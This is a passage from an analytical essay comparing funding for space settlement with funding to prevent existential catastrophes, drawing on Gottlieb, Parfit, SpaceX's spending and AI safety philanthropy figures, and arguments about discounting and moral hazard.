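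Choosing the project with the best score doesn't always give the best result. Suppose the budget is $10 billion. One project costs $6 billion and lowers the risk by 0.7 points, while two others cost $5 billion each and lower it by 0.5 points each. The $6 billion project has the best score, but funding it leaves too little money for either of the others, which together would lower the risk by 1 point. Settlement raises a similar problem because it is so large and half a settlement is of little use. A settlement that still needs parts from Earth gives little protection against a permanent catastrophe, so people who cannot afford to finish one might do better to spend the money elsewhere.

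Baum and Barrett point out that some projects lower several risks at once. Food stockpiles, spare factory capacity and self-sufficient communities would help after a war, an asteroid strike or a pandemic. They would not help if the disaster killed everyone, as a hostile superintelligence might. A settlement should get credit for every danger it guards against, but so should a refuge, which would probably cost less.

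### Where the money for space comes from

Gottlieb claims that much of the money for space would come from outside any fixed budget for survival, and this can be tested against actual spending. Gottlieb also reports Ord's suggestion that settlement might increase total spending on reducing existential risk.

SpaceX's accounts support the claim that the money is separate. The company has spent over $15 billion on Starship (The Next Web, *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*, 2026). Most of its income comes from its satellite internet service, Starlink. Starlink brought in most of the $11.4 billion that the connectivity business earned in 2025, and the company's total revenue was $18.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). Starlink's customers would be very unlikely to give the same money to a biosecurity charity instead. Starship also has a commercial use, since it can carry up to 60 of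 the next Starlink satellites at a time (The Standard, *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*).

SpaceX's accounts give less reason to hope that the budget for survival will grow. The company absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The Next Web reports that $12.7 billion of SpaceX's $20.7 billion in capital spending for 2025 went to AI, more than went to its rockets and satellites. Capital spending rose to about $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). So a company that many people admire for its plans to protect humanity is also paying to speed up AI, one of the main dangers.

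Spending on AI safety has grown for other reasons. Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) indicates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed about $177 million to AI safety in the first half of 2026, compared with just over $60 million in all of 2025. The bulletin attributes the growth mainly to donors who have worked on AI safety for years and to the OpenAI Foundation, not to people inspired by rockets.

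Much more money may become available. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across many causes, and asks how much of it AI safety could use well. The budget for preventing catastrophe is not fixed, but trained researchers may be harder to find than money.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
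| SpaceX's capital spending on AI | $12.7 billion | 2025 |
| NASA's exploration and space operations, which include most human spaceflight | About $12 billion | 2024 |
| SpaceX's research and development for Starship | $3 billion | 2025 |
| BARDA, the US agency that develops drugs and vaccines for biological emergencies | About $1 billion | 2024 |
| Longview's funding for AI safety | About $177 million | First half of 2026 |
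| The international staff of the Biological Weapons Convention | $1.4 million | About 2020 |

These figures leave out a lot, including AI companies' spending on safety and other governments' spending on biosecurity, but they show how little money goes to some kinds of prevention. One per cent of NASA's $12 billion would pay the Biological Weapons Convention's staff for more than 80 years. The figure for the convention, which Ord compared with the budget of a single McDonald's restaurant, comes from *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (Gottlieb, 2022).

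Government budgets are also closer to fixed than SpaceX's. The US Congress funds NASA in the same annual bill as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the federal centre that tests AI models, so a senator who wants more money for both may have to choose between them.

Commercial funding might also stop before a settlement could protect anyone. Gottlieb finds that mining the Moon for helium-3, a possible fuel for fusion power, would need only a small outpost. Asteroid mining would not need a colony. Businesses may therefore pay for rockets and bases but have no reason to make a settlement independent of Earth. That step is probably the most expensive, and it would still have to compete with other survival projects for money.

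Christopher Lankhof, in *Security among the stars*, expects curiosity, profit and national rivalry to drive space settlement whatever people think about extinction. He urges those who worry about extinction to influence the plans early. Influencing plans seems a better use of limited money than paying for rockets. A donor could fund things a commercial base would otherwise lack, such as computers with no link to Earth or a large store of spare parts.

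### What can wait

Research into controlling superintelligence is useless if it arrives after a misaligned AI has taken over. In the earlier example in which all the AI risk is shared, research that halved that risk in time would lower the chance of losing everything this century by 4.8 percentage points. Delaying an independent settlement by ten years would raise that chance by only about 0.3 points in the same example, if pandemics are equally likely in every decade.

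Money for settlement can also be invested and spent later. If a donor invests $1 billion at 3 per cent above inflation, it will be worth about $4.4 billion in 50 years. If transport to Mars costs a tenth as much by then, the fund could send about 44 times as much cargo as it could today. However, a catastrophe might happen before the money is spent.

Gottlieb says the case for hurrying depends partly on whether people are living at an especially critical time, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "hinge of history". But a high risk from AI in the next 20 years would be a reason to hurry prevention rather than settlement, because no settlement could be independent by then.

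Some research for settlement, especially studies of breeding in low gravity and of sealed ecosystems, should start early because nobody can rush it later. Both kinds of study cost far less than building a city, and better sealed ecosystems would also help refuges.

Waiting could also lead to better decisions. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on settling space or claiming its resources, so that nobody makes an irreversible choice before people have had time to think. Such a ban could still allow research stations. It would need a review date, or it might long outlast the reasons for it.

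### Passing the task to the next generation

Each generation could decide that the next one should build the settlement. Gottlieb calls this "buck-passing" and thinks democracies are especially prone to it. A country that pays for protection against extinction bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born. Future people can't vote, offer to share the cost or punish anyone for doing nothing. Once they are born, they too will be tempted to leave the work to the next generation, so it may never begin.

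People may also care less about those who will live later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit 100 years from now counts for less than 1 per cent of the same benefit today. Gottlieb cites a telephone survey in which people would give up 45 lives a century from now to save one today, and another study that put the ratio as high as 243 to one. When the psychologist Shane Frederick let people give their own figure instead of choosing between two programmes, the median was only 3.2 to one. The answers clearly depend heavily on the wording, so these surveys are poor evidence of how strongly people discount the future.

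NASA's history is better evidence. The agency's share of federal spending reached 4.4 per cent in 1966, when the United States was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon, and had fallen to 0.5 per cent by 2018. In 1972 more than 60 per cent of Americans in one survey thought the country spent too much on space. Voters paid for Apollo while it offered a victory over a rival, but a self-sufficient settlement would take several generations and might benefit none of the people who started it.

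Gottlieb fears that countries will start building a colony only when they see a disaster coming, and that a colony built in a hurry would probably have serious flaws, however much governments spent on it. A dictatorship might plan further ahead, though mainly to keep itself in power. He would prefer citizens' assemblies that advise governments on behalf of future people, or even a second house of parliament with that duty.

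Gottlieb's argument does not show that every delay is selfish. A generation that saves money, does the slow research and says what would make it start building has a plan, while one that does none of these things is leaving the problem to its children. A generation is less likely to leave prevention to later ones when the danger is near, because the people who pay for it are also among those it protects.

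### Saving people and saving the species

Prevention protects the people left behind on Earth, whom Joy worried about, whereas a settlement mainly protects the species.

The pandemic illustration shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a global catastrophe that stops short of extinction kills 90 per cent of the world's eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is about 728 million, so halving the chance that the pathogen escapes would save 364 million lives on average. A Martian settlement of one million people that halved the last factor would reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount, but it would save only about 5,000 lives on average, all of them among the settlers.

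Whether this difference should decide how to spend the money depends on why extinction is bad. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a larger moral difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because killing the last 1 per cent would also destroy humanity's whole future.

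Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar question to people in Britain and the United States. Most ranked the outcomes as Parfit did, with extinction the worst. But as Parfit had guessed, most of those who did disagreed with him about which difference was greater. Only about 23.5 per cent of them agreed, according to Gottlieb.

Gottlieb leans towards Parfit's view. He cites an estimate that humanity has a 1 per cent chance of lasting for the billion years that Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people in each century. The expected number of future people is then 10¹⁵. If their lives would be good, and creating a good life counts as much as saving one, cutting extinction risk by half a percentage point is worth five trillion lives. Prevention would also save 364 million people, but that hardly changes the total, so the cheaper project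 would be better. The total would be far smaller if Thorstad's doubts about how long humanity will last are right.

On a strict "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher John Broome explained that if a person never lives, there is nobody for whom that could be worse. So extinction is terrible because of the deaths, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. A settlement would then be worth little more than the lives of the settlers it saved.

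Baum and Barrett also criticise Parfit's comparison, but for assuming that the surviving 1 per cent would rebuild. If they had only an even chance of doing so, the war that killed 99 per cent would already have destroyed half of humanity's expected future. Prevention would avoid that loss as well, whereas settlers might be too few or too far away to help the survivors on Earth rebuild.

All these views therefore strongly support prevention, but they differ enormously on the value of settlement. *Extinction of the human species* adds that wars and pandemics would be worth preventing even if they could never kill everyone, and that a civilisation able to handle them would be better prepared for something worse. Someone who cares only about the species might still choose settlement if it reduced the risk of extinction more cheaply, but nobody has shown that it would.

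James Schwartz and colleagues, whom Gottlieb quotes, offer one answer to Joy. They argue that if people have a duty to protect human life, they owe it to all humans, so settlement must not replace efforts to reduce the dangers on Earth. Joy's objection is strongest when a government pays for settlement by cutting prevention, and much weaker when internet subscriptions fund it.

### Whether a second home would make people careless

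Deudney rejects settlement as a response to Earth's problems partly because of "significant moral hazards." A moral hazard arises when protection against a loss makes people less careful to avoid it. If leaders thought humanity would survive on Mars whatever happened on Earth, they might take more risks with AI or dangerous pathogens.

A little carelessness on Earth could cancel the benefit of a fragile settlement. If the settlement has a chance k of surviving a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth, it multiplies the risk of extinction by 1 − k. Carelessness cancels that benefit if it multiplies the chance of such a catastrophe by 1/(1 − k), which is a 43 per cent increase if k is 30 per cent and an 11 per cent increase if k is 10 per cent. Any increase would leave everyone still on Earth worse off.

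But a settlement would not save the people on Earth, so they would have no selfish reason to relax about preventing catastrophe. The worry that they might relax applies mainly to leaders who care more about the survival of the species than about individual people, or who expect to be on Mars themselves.

Evidence from other kinds of protection is mixed. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that banking crises were more likely in countries that formally insured bank deposits, especially where regulation was weak. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant sign that American seat belt laws made people drive more dangerously. In a German experiment, Christine Merk and colleagues told some participants about a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants spent more of their own money offsetting carbon emissions, perhaps because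 the plan alarmed them.

The German experiment is the closest comparison because it also concerned a backup plan for a whole planet, but it tested ordinary people rather than governments or companies. The result for banks may be a better guide to organisations that profit from taking risks, and it suggests keeping strict rules on Earth however well a settlement is doing. Musk, whose companies build both rockets and powerful AI, has said that AI could follow people to Mars, so his work on both is not evidence that the hope of reaching Mars has made him careless.
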